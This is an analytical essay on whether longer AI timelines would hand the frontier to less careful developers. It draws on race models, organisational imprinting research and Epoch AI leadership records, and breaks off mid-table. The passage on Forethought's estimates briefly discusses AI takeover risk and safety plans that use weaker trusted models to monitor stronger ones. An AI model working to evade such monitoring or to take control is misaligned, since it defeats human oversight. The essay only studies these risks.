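# Whether Later AI Frontier Leaders Would Be Less Safety-Conscious Than Today's

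## The claim that today's leading AI companies are unusually careful

Some researchers think that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a global catastrophe, either because people misuse it or because a very capable system pursues goals that nobody intended. Most people who worry about this want dangerous systems to arrive later, to leave more time for safety research and laws. One argument for wanting them sooner is that the companies leading the field today happen to be unusually careful. On this view, one of these companies will probably build dangerous AI if it arrives soon, but if it takes another ten or twenty years, developers who care less about safety may have overtaken them.

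The *frontier* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and, by extension, the organisations that build them. In 2026 the leaders are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, through its subsidiary Google DeepMind. *Longer timelines* are scenarios in which AI that could cause a global catastrophe arrives later, for example in 2035 or 2045 instead of 2027. The delay may not be deliberate, since the research may turn out to be harder than people expected.

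*Safety-conscious* here means willing to give up speed, revenue or capability to lower the chance of a catastrophe. Observers usually have to infer this willingness from what a company's leaders seem to believe about the risk, or from what they announce, and neither is a reliable guide. A chief executive can worry a great deal about the danger and still release a product on schedule because a rival is about to do the same. A company can publish warnings about human extinction without giving anything up, and the warnings may even help it recruit. A company with no view on catastrophe may hold a product back because its lawyers fear a lawsuit. The sacrifices are what lower the risk, but a company's willingness to make them is the hardest part to observe, because a company that has never had to choose between safety and revenue has left no record of how it would choose.

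"Unusually careful" is also a comparison. A company could be much less careful than the danger warrants and still be more careful than the company that would otherwise lead. So someone can think poorly of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and still accept the argument.

### What the founders said they were for

The claim is somewhat plausible at first because all three organisations have founders who talked about catastrophe early on, when few others in the technology industry did. Scott Alexander (2022) even says that safety proponents started the best AI companies for safety reasons. His essay, *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, is about why people worried about AI were on such friendly terms with the companies building it.

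DeepMind was the earliest of today's leading AI companies. Its co-founder Shane Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Another co-founder, Demis Hassabis, has said that when such systems are close, it might be best to stop improving their performance and analyse them in minute detail, with help from the world's best mathematicians. Alexander guesses that DeepMind hoped to gather the talent in one place under safety-minded leaders, so that nobody would have to race. He did not know whether those ideals still influenced the company by 2022, when Google was reducing its autonomy.

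In its 2018 charter, OpenAI states its mission as making sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. The charter's most unusual promise is that OpenAI would stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI made this promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

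The promise is striking for a company to make, but it is narrow. OpenAI named no outside judge of whether a rival was safety-conscious. The clause also covers only safety-conscious rivals, so OpenAI remained free to race a careless one, which is the case that worries people who fear a change of leaders. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI later cited this clause and a cap on its shareholders' returns as protections against its own incentives. OpenAI has since dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, which it changed six times in nine years, as Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*.

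A group of safety researchers left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which they presented as a more safety-conscious alternative. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the company's reasons for existing. Nobody knows how to train very powerful AI systems so that they reliably behave well. Many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Safety research therefore needs an institution that can build large models and puts safety first. Anthropic acknowledged that such an institution may speed up the arrival of the technology it fears.

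The same document contains one example of Anthropic making a sacrifice for safety, by the company's own account. Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to release Claude once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. The sacrifice was modest, a delay of several months in a young market. Anthropic also said it planned to commit publicly to developing models past a certain level of capability only if they could meet safety standards.

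The founding logic of both OpenAI and Anthropic included a version of the claim that a careful organisation does little good unless it is at the front. OpenAI wrote in its charter that advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough without a place at the cutting edge. But each new careful company is also another competitor. Alexander notes that OpenAI can hardly say it was trying to avoid a race, since its creation probably started one with DeepMind. When OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever left years later to found another safety-focused company, a commenter on the forum thread *Ilya Sutskever is starting Safe Superintelligence Inc* complained that engineers keep leaving AI organisations to start supposedly safer ones, which market pressure then draws into the race. This is one commenter's impression and not a finding, but it is a reason to treat a founding mission as much better evidence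 of what the founders believed than of what the company will prioritise a decade later.

### Who made the claim

The argument took its present form on blogs and forums in 2022 and 2023, mostly among people in the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers and funders who work on preventing AI catastrophes. Their remarks about particular companies describe those companies as they were then.

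In his essay, Alexander argued that if the safety community campaigned to shame AI companies, as environmentalists do with oil companies, it would mostly hurt the companies that could be shamed, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If those slowed down, the lead would pass to the companies just behind, such as Facebook and Salesforce, which he thought cared less. He asked whether people would prefer that OpenAI built superintelligence in 2040 or that Facebook did in 2044, then added China in 2048 as another possibility. He preferred OpenAI because it would probably try whatever half-finished safety measures existed by then, even if they took time and money, whereas Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had called warnings about existential risk irresponsible. Alexander said that he had invented the dates and recognised that much of his argument depended on them. If the real gap were thirty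 years, safety techniques might improve so much that even the sceptics would use them.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) listed this argument among the reasons people gave her for dismissing the idea of slowing AI down, which she thought deserved far more attention. As she summarised it, criticism mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful companies, and then "the reckless ones will get there first."

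This version of the argument conflates slowing only the careful companies with delaying everyone. Slowing only the careful companies changes who is ahead at once, even if timelines stay the same. A delay for everyone changes who leads only if the extra years let another organisation catch up. A general fall in AI funding, one of Grace's examples of slowing, would be closer to a delay for everyone, as would an unexpected technical obstacle. In Alexander's example, the delay from 2040 to 2044 happens because the careful companies slow down, so his comparison is about selective restraint. To study the effect of longer timelines, we would need to compare OpenAI in 2040 with whichever organisation would lead in 2044 after a delay that affected all of them. That organisation might still be Facebook, but the shaming campaign in Alexander's example is not evidence that it would be.

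In *AGI Timelines in Governance* (19 December 2022), Siméon Campos and Amber Dawn Ace compared worlds in which AGI arrives before 2030 with worlds in which it arrives after. If it arrived before 2030, they gave an 85% chance that it would come from an organisation that was already trying to build it. They argued that building very large models takes accumulated expertise, including internal software libraries and a stock of tricks, which a newcomer could hardly assemble within a couple of years. That left fewer than 15 companies, with OpenAI and DeepMind the most likely. This mattered, they argued, because those two were more concerned about safety than others. Both had teams working on alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), and their leaders had expressed commitments to safety. Campos and Ace wrote that Meta and Amazon seemed less interested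 in safety.

Campos and Ace expected a more crowded field if AGI arrived after 2030. They gave a 90% chance that more companies would have joined the race, an 80% chance that some governments would have, and an 85% chance that China would be more likely to lead than in the earlier period. They warned that these estimates were tentative. Their evidence for the difference in care is also thin. Having an alignment team takes some resources, but a company can express a commitment to safety with almost no effort. Their ranking of likely builders also does not name Anthropic, which had already existed for more than a year and is now one of the three leaders.

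*Are short timelines actually bad?*, a forum post that appears to date from early 2023, includes "Keep the good guys in the lead" in its list of reasons for speeding AI up. The writer thought it lucky that the dominant companies respected safety as much as they did, and cited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had said publicly that the bad case for AI was "lights out for all of us." This impressed the writer because such a remark could hurt the business. A commenter replied that many safety-conscious employees had already left OpenAI over Altman's position on safety, and that such talk was probably good for business because it helped reassure the remaining staff that they were doing good. Neither offered data, but the commenter identified a weakness in the argument: the writer had taken Altman's statement as a sign of willingness to sacrifice profit for safety, when there was a simpler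 explanation for it.

Another commenter on the same post agreed that speeding up the better companies relative to the others would have some value, if it could be done, and that longer timelines might well mean more competitors, which seemed bad. But the commenter was very unsure how large these effects were, and still supported slowing AI.

Zach Stein-Perlman's LessWrong post *Slowing AI: Foundations* (2023) states the argument most precisely. He wrote that slowing AI causes the set of leading companies to be more "resampled" from the possibilities. With more time, other organisations may replace some of today's leaders, which is bad to the extent that today's leaders are unusually good. He treated the danger of slowing only the safer companies separately. His brief evidence that today's leaders are good was that the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic seemed pretty reasonable, as far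 as he knew.

Several people who raised this consideration did not consider it decisive. Stein-Perlman thought total risk would be lower if powerful AI arrived later. The writer who wanted the good guys in the lead would still have slowed progress if given the choice, but was less sure that a complete five-year stop was right. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) granted that other companies or a government project might have overtaken today's leaders by 2035, but still judged the risk of an AI takeover to be lower on longer timelines.

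### The four premises

Most of these writers moved quickly from "the leaders are careful" to "a change of leaders would be bad". The full argument needs more than that:

1. The present leaders are more safety-conscious than the organisations that now stand behind them.
2. More time makes it likelier that a different organisation takes the lead.
3. The organisation that takes it would be less safety-conscious than the one it replaces.
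4. How careful the leader is makes a real difference to the chance of catastrophe.

Even if runners-up such as Meta and Amazon cared less about safety than OpenAI in 2022, it would not follow that the leader in 2040 will care less. That leader may be a company nobody has founded yet, or Meta under different management and different laws. Anthropic is a partial counterexample, a newcomer that reached the frontier while advertising more caution than the company its founders had left. We can't infer from one case how often this will happen.

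The claim that a leading company's care reduces the risk also needs an argument. Stein-Perlman conceded that a safer company could still cause an existential catastrophe, but thought it more likely to slow down near the end, deploy its systems cautiously, and accept the extra cost of making a critical model safe. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests why leaders' values might matter so much. It argues that cautious companies have the same financial incentives as reckless ones to ignore inconvenient safety research, and that the character of the people in charge keeps them from doing so. If that is right, the protection is rather fragile, since a company can replace its chief executive without losing its place at the frontier.

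How much a leader's care matters depends on how hard the safety problem is. Anthropic described a range of cases. If existing techniques are already largely sufficient, even a fairly careless leader would probably avoid an accidental catastrophe, though misuse would remain a danger. If the problem is solvable but takes a great deal of work, the leader's willingness to do it could decide the outcome. If the problem is essentially unsolvable, careful engineering does not help, and the only useful form of care is a willingness to stop and to persuade everyone else to stop. In that case, the companies just behind the leader matter about as much as the leader does, because any of them could continue alone.

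The risk that a delay adds through a change of leader is roughly the increase in the chance of a change multiplied by the extra risk of catastrophe under the new leader. As a made-up example, if ten more years raised the chance of a change by 50 percentage points, and the risk under the new leader were 4 points higher than under the old one, the delay would add 2 points of risk. That increase would have to be weighed against other effects the delay might have, such as better safety techniques. If either factor is close to zero, the argument is weak even if its other premises are true.

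Critics have two main replies. The first is that the present leaders' commitments are weak, so little would be lost if someone else took over. If that is right, the 4 points shrink towards zero. The second is that safety practice could improve with time, so whoever leads in 2045 might be more careful than any company is today. This could even make the figure negative, if newcomers adopt the better practices faster than the old leaders do. A change of leader would then be a reason to welcome the delay.

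## Why a change of leaders could mean less caution, in theory

In a hypothetical ranking of the ten organisations that could plausibly lead AI development, from most to least careful, the present leader is third. If it falls behind and each of the other nine is equally likely to replace it, the new leader will probably be less careful, because seven of the nine are less careful and only two are more careful. This is true even though no organisation has changed its behaviour and nothing in the process favours the careless ones. This is what Stein-Perlman meant by resampling.

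By the same reasoning, anyone who thinks the present leaders are less cautious than average should want a change of leaders. The relevant average is that of the small and unusual group of organisations that could take the lead. OpenAI may be more careful than a typical software company, but a typical software company can't afford to train a frontier model. If reaching the frontier takes researchers trained at today's leading companies, the successors may closely resemble those companies.

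### Who enters late, and who overtakes

Who leads in AI depends partly on why organisations enter the field. When DeepMind and OpenAI started, building AGI looked like an odd way to spend money. Most of the people who chose to do it believed that AI could become enormously powerful, which is also a reason to fear it. This may be why the founders of the present leaders talked about catastrophe so early. A company that enters today needs no unusual beliefs, because it can see that customers pay for AI. A government may enter because it wants military power. These motives don't make an organisation reckless, but they don't give it a reason to worry about catastrophe either.

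That explanation is plausible, but it gives the early entrants a little too much credit. Someone who expects AI to be enormously powerful also has a reason to want to own it, so early entry may have selected for ambition as much as for worry. Later entrants will also have seen more evidence of danger than anyone had in 2015, and they will probably face more regulation. Even a company that cares only about profit will take precautions if it would otherwise lose its licence.

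The race to overtake also gives less cautious developers an advantage, because precautions take time. *To regulate or not* (2019) models developers racing over a number of rounds towards supremacy in some area of AI. Those who take precautions spend resources on them and move at normal speed, while those who skip them move faster but risk a disaster that harms only themselves. The fastest developer collects a benefit in each round and a much larger prize at the end. If a careful company and a careless one start level in such a race, the careless one will pull ahead unless it suffers a disaster.

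Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a similar game in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied. On average, the winners had chosen Unsafe more often than the losers. This follows almost directly from the rules, but it is the same selection effect that worries people about AI, where the leading organisation is more likely than its rivals to have cut corners.

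A longer race can weaken or reverse this effect. In models of this kind, developers who ignore safety dominate when the prize is close. When the prize is far away, it counts for less in each round, and a developer can do well by acting safely as long as its rivals do, even if developers find it hard to monitor one another. Longer timelines might therefore favour careful developers, which is the opposite of what the resampling argument predicts.

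The other is a heavier penalty for carelessness. Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model, in which strategies that earn more become more common. When the maximum chance of a setback was 10% and success strongly affected which strategies spread, the winning strategy was to always be unsafe. At 90%, it was to start safe and then respond to what the opponent did. A strict liability law could have a similar effect on AI companies if it made careless ones pay for the harm they risked.

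### Putting numbers on the trade-off

A simple formula combines the chance of a change of leader with changes in how careful everyone is:

**Expected care at year T = s(L + aT) + (1 − s)(R + bT)**

The formula averages how careful the present leaders and their possible successors would be T years from now, weighting each group by its chance of leading then. The chance that one of the present leaders still leads is s. L is how careful the present leaders are today, and R is the same for their possible successors. The present leaders' care changes by a each year, and the successors' by b.

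This example uses invented numbers. Care is scored from 0 to 4, like a grade point average, and the present leaders score 2.3 while their successors score 0.8. Each year there is a 5% chance that a successor displaces the present leaders, who then never regain the lead. The chance that one of the present leaders still leads after ten years is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. If nobody's level of care changes, expected care is then 0.60 × 2.3 + 0.40 × 0.8 = 1.70. The ten-year delay therefore lowers expected care by 0.60 points.

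A small improvement would offset this. If every organisation became more careful by 0.06 points a year, the gain over ten years would also be 0.60 points, so the delay would not change expected care. At that rate, an organisation would take almost 17 years to improve by one point.

The result is sensitive to the inputs. In each row below, the present leaders start at 2.3.

| Yearly chance of displacement | Years | Successors' care today | Chance a present leader still leads | Expected care with no improvement | Yearly improvement that cancels the fall |
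|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 1.70 | 0.060 |
| 2% | 10 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 2.03 | 0.027 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 1.32 | 0.098 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 1.34 | 0.048 |
| 5% | 10 | 1.8 | 0.60 | 2.10 | 0.020 |

The expected loss of care from a change of leader is larger after a twenty-year delay than after a ten-year delay, but a slower rate of improvement is enough to make it up. A change of leader can't lower care by more than the difference between the two groups, here 1.5 points, while improvement keeps adding up until organisations reach the top of the scale. If all organisations improve by 0.06 points a year, expected care would be lowest after a moderate delay. It would dip to about 2.26 after five years, return to 2.3 after ten and reach about 2.54 after twenty.

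The two groups could change at different rates. Suppose the present leaders' score falls by 0.05 points a year under commercial pressure, while stricter laws raise the successors' score by 0.10. After ten years both groups would score 1.8, so a change of leader would make no difference at that point and would be an improvement in later years.

The formula assumes that a company's chance of keeping the lead does not depend on how careful it is. That assumption could matter a great deal, because if precautions are slow and expensive, the present leaders that stay careful are the most likely to fall behind. One that is still in front in 2036 may be there because it gave up its precautions. The formula also measures how careful the leaders are, not how likely a catastrophe is. If preventing a catastrophe takes a score of 3, a fall from 2.3 to 1.7 may hardly change the risk, since neither score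 is enough.

### Whether founding values last

Whether today's leaders become more or less careful depends partly on how long their companies' founding values survive. Organisation researchers call the lasting effect of an organisation's founding conditions *imprinting*. Hannan, Baron and colleagues tested a version of this idea on young Silicon Valley technology companies in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (2006). Interviewers asked founders what organisational model they had started with. The researchers coded the answers by what tied employees to the company, how it controlled their work and how it selected them. They then tracked the companies until June 2001.

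Companies that changed their founding model were more likely to fail, and those that had gone public grew more slowly in market value. Hiring an outsider as chief executive also slowed growth in market value but had no appreciable effect on the chance of failure. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001), an earlier study of high-technology start-ups, found that changing the model made more employees leave, which may partly explain why companies that did so fared worse.

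This suggests how a safety mission could last. If researchers joined Anthropic because it promised caution, dropping that caution could drive them away, and they could easily find work elsewhere. Hannan and colleagues noted that Silicon Valley's labour market was similarly tight when they studied it, so employees lost little by leaving a company whose identity they rejected.

But the study was about how companies treat their employees, and according to it, products and senior leadership could change without disturbing a company's identity. An AI company could go on hiring and managing researchers as before while spending less on testing its models. These findings don't imply that the company would suffer as a result. The result for outside chief executives isn't reassuring either, because it suggests that a company can survive losing the person its caution depended on.

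A founding value can also last in name while its meaning changes. De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips (2020), in *Imprinting Beyond the Founding Phase*, observed a social venture whose founders left soon after setting it up. The founders' imprint lasted, but its function and how it was expressed changed over time. Something similar could happen at an AI company if "safety" came to mean preventing embarrassing chatbot answers and the people working on catastrophic risks lost their funding.

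*Mission drift* is the gradual loss of an organisation's original purpose to other goals, often revenue. Investors are one likely cause, because training frontier models takes far more money than founders have. Wasserman (2017) estimated that each additional level of founder control (keeping the chief executive's job or control of the board) lowers a start-up's valuation by 17.1 to 22.0%. The trade-off was particularly strong in companies at least three years old. A founder who insists on control to protect a safety mission therefore has to give up a larger share of the company to raise the same amount, which is a disadvantage against rivals who don't insist.

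Investors also influence companies more directly. Founders and chief executives told Hannan's team that they had sometimes moved to stricter management under pressure from investors, particularly when money was short, according to Stanford GSB (2007). Investors most often fire a founder because they want the company to grow in a different direction, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *What happens to a business when the founder leaves*. In the same article, the management professor Danny Kim argued that founders are particularly well placed to change a company from within because they have the authority to do it. A founder's presence therefore doesn't guarantee caution, since a founder who has lost interest in safety could presumably abandon it more easily than a hired executive could.

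Longer timelines would give these pressures more time to take effect. As the companies grew into large sellers of ordinary AI products, their shareholders would have more reason to want a chief executive who puts profit first. But shareholders might also see clearer evidence of danger by then, and a very profitable company can afford more precautions than a struggling one.

A company's values can change when staff leave. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that by August 2026, OpenAI had lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems, a former head of its mission alignment team and a former leader of its safety teams. People leave jobs for many reasons, so these departures don't prove that OpenAI had become less careful. But if such people leave because they object to a company's direction, their loss gives the company a reason to change course while leaving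 fewer people there to push for it. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused some of its work that month. If he is right, the threat of resignations can restrain a company, at least while it still employs people who would resign over safety.

### Whether a leader's position matters more than its values

An organisation's caution might depend mostly on how close the rivals are, rather than being a trait it keeps wherever it stands in the race, as assumed so far. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which every team has the same values. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety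 level is the chance that all goes well, so a level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

The teams also have a level of *enmity* towards one another, ranging from 0, where a team does not mind if a rival succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.2, and a lead of 0.4 gives 0.8. If the leader were any safer than this ratio, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking, so the leader's caution depends on how much its closest rival minds losing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expressed something close to maximum enmity in September 2026 when he said of China, "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then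 nothing else matters" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

In this model, replacing the leader with another team that has the same lead doesn't change the risk. Longer timelines could still raise it by letting more teams into the race, which Campos and Ace thought very likely after 2030. Suppose that capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is 0.5. By Armstrong and colleagues' formula for public information, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the chance of disaster from about 42% to 67%. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the same increase raises the chance from zero to 60%.

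However, extra competitors can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks with safety, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. But today's leading companies know a good deal about one another because they publish test results and release products.

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gives some support to the idea that position matters. They had planned to test whether people behaved more safely when the maximum chance of a setback was 90% instead of 60%, and found no difference. People's attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns. In the fullest versions of the analysis, seeing an opponent choose Unsafe nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose it in the next round. Players who were ahead tended to choose Unsafe less often, but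 this result was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for each player's first move.

That first move, made before players had seen their opponent do anything, also predicted later ones, so disposition probably mattered too. The players were individuals in a short game where a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and the patterns came from exploratory analysis. These patterns are a reason to take the effect seriously, but we can't use them to estimate how large it would be among companies.

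If position matters this much, comparisons between leaders and runners-up are misleading. A company may cut corners because it is behind, and take more care once it has a comfortable lead. A present leader may look careful only while it has room to spare. The gap between L and R would then be partly a result of the ranking, and a change of leader would reduce caution by less than the formula suggests.

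### If the least careful developer sets the risk

Both the formula and the model by Armstrong and colleagues assume that the risk depends on the leader's care. This makes sense if the first very powerful system settles the outcome, because whoever controls it can stop everyone else. It makes less sense if several developers reach a dangerous level within a year or two of one another, because any of them could then lose control of a system or release one that helps someone build a biological weapon. The risk would depend mostly on the least careful of these developers.

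In that case it hardly matters who leads. If the successor in the worked example, with a score of 0.8, already follows closely enough to build dangerous systems soon after the leader does, then the least careful capable developer scores 0.8 today. With no improvement, it will still score 0.8 in ten years, whether or not it has taken the lead. The formula reduces to R + bT, and a delay helps if the careless developers improve at all. Giving equal weight to the leader and the least careful developer would halve the loss in the example, from 0.60 points to 0.30.

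A delay could still do harm by giving more developers time to reach the dangerous level. If each has a 20% chance of being reckless, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is reckless is about 49% with three developers and 89% with ten. This is a serious worry about longer timelines, but it is separate from the worry about a change of leaders, because it would remain even if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept the top three places. A law that bound all developers would change the calculation, because their chances of being reckless would no longer be independent.

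A careful leader could still help in such a world by developing defences or warning governments, but only if its lead gave it enough time. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported the industry's view in July 2026 that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone." More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to support an international framework that could slow development. If a company can't slow down without losing its lead, its good intentions do little to protect against a less careful rival, which makes a rule for all companies more attractive.

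A commenter on *How to think about slowing AI* objected to the claim that it is bad for safety-conscious labs to slow down and lose their lead, calling it "a very simplistic model" that underestimates what a careful developer could achieve by acting alone. The commenter argued that drastic action by one party can make new policies politically possible, and credited the public warnings of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, with a huge effect on other researchers. The comparison is loose, because neither was giving up a company's market. Still, the formula omits a possible effect of stopping. A company that stopped and explained why would reduce the chance that a present leader stays in front, but it might also make its successors more careful.

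### Forethought's estimates

In a January 2026 note, Forethought gives the most explicit guesses about who would lead on different timelines. It compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 world, one of today's leaders very likely builds the first transformative AI. In the 2045 world, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead.

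Mia and Will made separate estimates for the note. Will put the chance that the United States, rather than China, wins the race at 95% for 2027, 80% for 2035 and 50% for 2045. For the same dates, Mia put the chance that China gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, at 10%, 30% and 50%.

Will's figures set an upper limit on the chance that a present leader still leads, because all three present leaders are American-owned and a new American company could also take the lead. The figures imply that the lead passes to China at a rate of about 2% a year between 2027 and 2035 and almost 5% a year over the next decade. Changes of leader within the United States would raise the total rate of turnover further. The 5% in the worked example is therefore not an extreme assumption, although Will's figures are also only one person's judgement.

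Forethought also expected the AI safety community to lose influence. Many of its members work at the present leaders or collaborate with them, so a new safety technique has a fair chance of reaching the people who train the models. With more time, the field would become more crowded and government control more likely. Forethought expected decision-makers in a government project to be harder to reach than company executives are now, even if the community spent years building political connections. The community would have less influence still if the leading developers were in China. The resampling argument therefore has some force even if the next leader's executives are as worried as today's, because they may have fewer people around them who know how to address the risks.

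Forethought still judged takeover risk to be lower on longer timelines, partly because more money and researchers would have gone into preventing a takeover and people would understand the problem better. It also expected AI to improve more gradually once it had automated its own research. That would help the many safety plans that use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones, because these plans work badly when capabilities jump. Forethought took seriously the opposing point that present models may be unusually easy to train to respect human values because they learn from human writing, and that developers may later have moved on to a more dangerous method.

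The note's numerical model does not estimate that risk or how careful companies are. It estimates how good the future would be if AI did not take over, as a fraction of a near-best outcome. Both authors gave 2035 the highest value. Mia's figures were 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045, and Will's were 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. The decline after 2035 comes mainly from the growing influence of authoritarian governments. Both thought that if China dominated, there was about an even chance that a handful of people would end up controlling nearly all the world's resources. They had little confidence in the ranking, and wrote that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily have put short timelines first.

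## The record of which companies have led

The resampling argument depends on the lead in AI changing hands. The public record covers about three and a half years. The lead changed often in that time, but only among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### How Epoch ranks models

Developers compare models using *benchmarks*, fixed sets of problems scored as a percentage. No single benchmark can rank models over several years, because early models score close to zero on the hard ones and later models close to 100% on the easy ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore combines more than 50 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which resembles the one examiners use to compare students who sat different exams.

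Epoch estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark. It then assumes that

**expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))**

A model should score 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The benchmark's slope determines how sharply scores rise around that point. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, so it can compare two models that have scores on different benchmarks, as long as other models have scores on both.

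Epoch fixed the index's arbitrary scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete, as measured by the research group METR. Epoch warns that developers can tune their models to do well on benchmarks. There is some evidence that *open-weight* developers, who publish their trained models for anyone to download, do this more aggressively, so their scores may understate how far behind they are.

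### Who has held the top spot

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models from then until June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at 98 days.

In seven of those 17 cases, OpenAI overtook its own model. The lead passed between companies ten times, if we count both Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which were released on the same day, 5 February 2026. GPT-5.3 Codex scored slightly higher.

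Some of these changes depend on very small differences in score. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error, and it re-estimates old scores as new results come in. In Epoch AI's scores of 1 September 2026, Opus 4.6 is 0.09 points short of the lead and no longer counts as a leader. The order of the top two models in June also depends on which edition of the scores is used. ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. Fable 5 was 0.3 points behind in the table Epoch published with its count of leaders, but 0.8 points ahead in the September scores. By the September scores, the lead changed companies nine times, including when Fable 5 overtook GPT-5.5 Pro.

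By those scores, OpenAI led for 81% of the time between GPT-4's release and 1 September 2026, Anthropic for 16% and Google for 3%. If these three differ much in how careful they are, even a delay of a few months could matter by changing which one leads. But the new leader could just as easily be more careful as less careful.

The same companies remained near the top later in the year. On 4 September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ranked just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the model index published by the company Artificial Analysis (2026). Five days later, the two were tied. In November, OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, took second place on the index.

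These rankings can miss models that are not yet public. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic's partners were already using Claude Mythos Preview to find software bugs when Anthropic announced it in April 2026. Epoch's table lists an early version of that model without a score. The company at the top of the index may therefore not have the most capable system.

### How much three and a half years can tell us

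Suppose outsiders take the lead at a constant average rate of λ times a year. The chance that none does so in 3.5 years is e^(−3.5λ), which falls to 5% when λ is about 0.86. At 95% confidence, the record rules out only higher rates. At a rate of 0.86, the chance of an outsider taking the lead in any given year would be 58%, so even very rapid turnover is compatible with the record so far.

| Yearly chance that an outsider takes the lead | Chance of seeing none in 3.5 years |
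|---|---|
| 1% | 97% |
| 5% | 84% |
| 20% | 46% |
| 50% | 9% |

The 5% rate in the earlier worked example fits the record well, but so does 1%, and 20% would not be surprising. A forecast therefore depends heavily on what we assumed before looking at the data. The chance that no outsider leads during the next ten years is 26% if we start by treating every rate as equally plausible, and 51% if we start with the Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative that gives more weight to low rates.

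Even the count of zero reflects some hindsight, because we call Anthropic a present leader partly because it took the lead. If we had fixed the list of incumbents in December 2022, when Campos and Ace left Anthropic out of their ranking, we would have counted Claude 3 Opus as a case of an outsider taking the lead. One such event in 3.5 years suggests a rate of about 0.29 a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.007 to 1.6.

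Another outsider, Elon Musk's xAI, nearly took the lead in July 2025 when it released Grok 4. The model scored 0.6 points below OpenAI's o3-pro in Epoch AI's September 2026 table, well within the margin of error. With a slightly higher score, xAI would have led for four weeks, until GPT-5 came out. A year earlier, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B had fallen 1.0 point short of the lead.

But a four-week lead would not have mattered much. The leader that matters is the one in front when AI becomes dangerous, and a company that leads often but briefly is unlikely to be in front then. Google has taken the lead twice since 2023 but has held it only 3% of the time. The calculation above estimates the chance that an outsider ever leads, so it overstates the chance that one is leading when AI becomes dangerous.

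### How far behind the other developers are

The table lists each developer's best model by Epoch AI's scores of 1 September 2026. The lag is the time from the first release of any model that reached that score to the release of the listed model.

| Developer | Best model | Score | Points behind the leader | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
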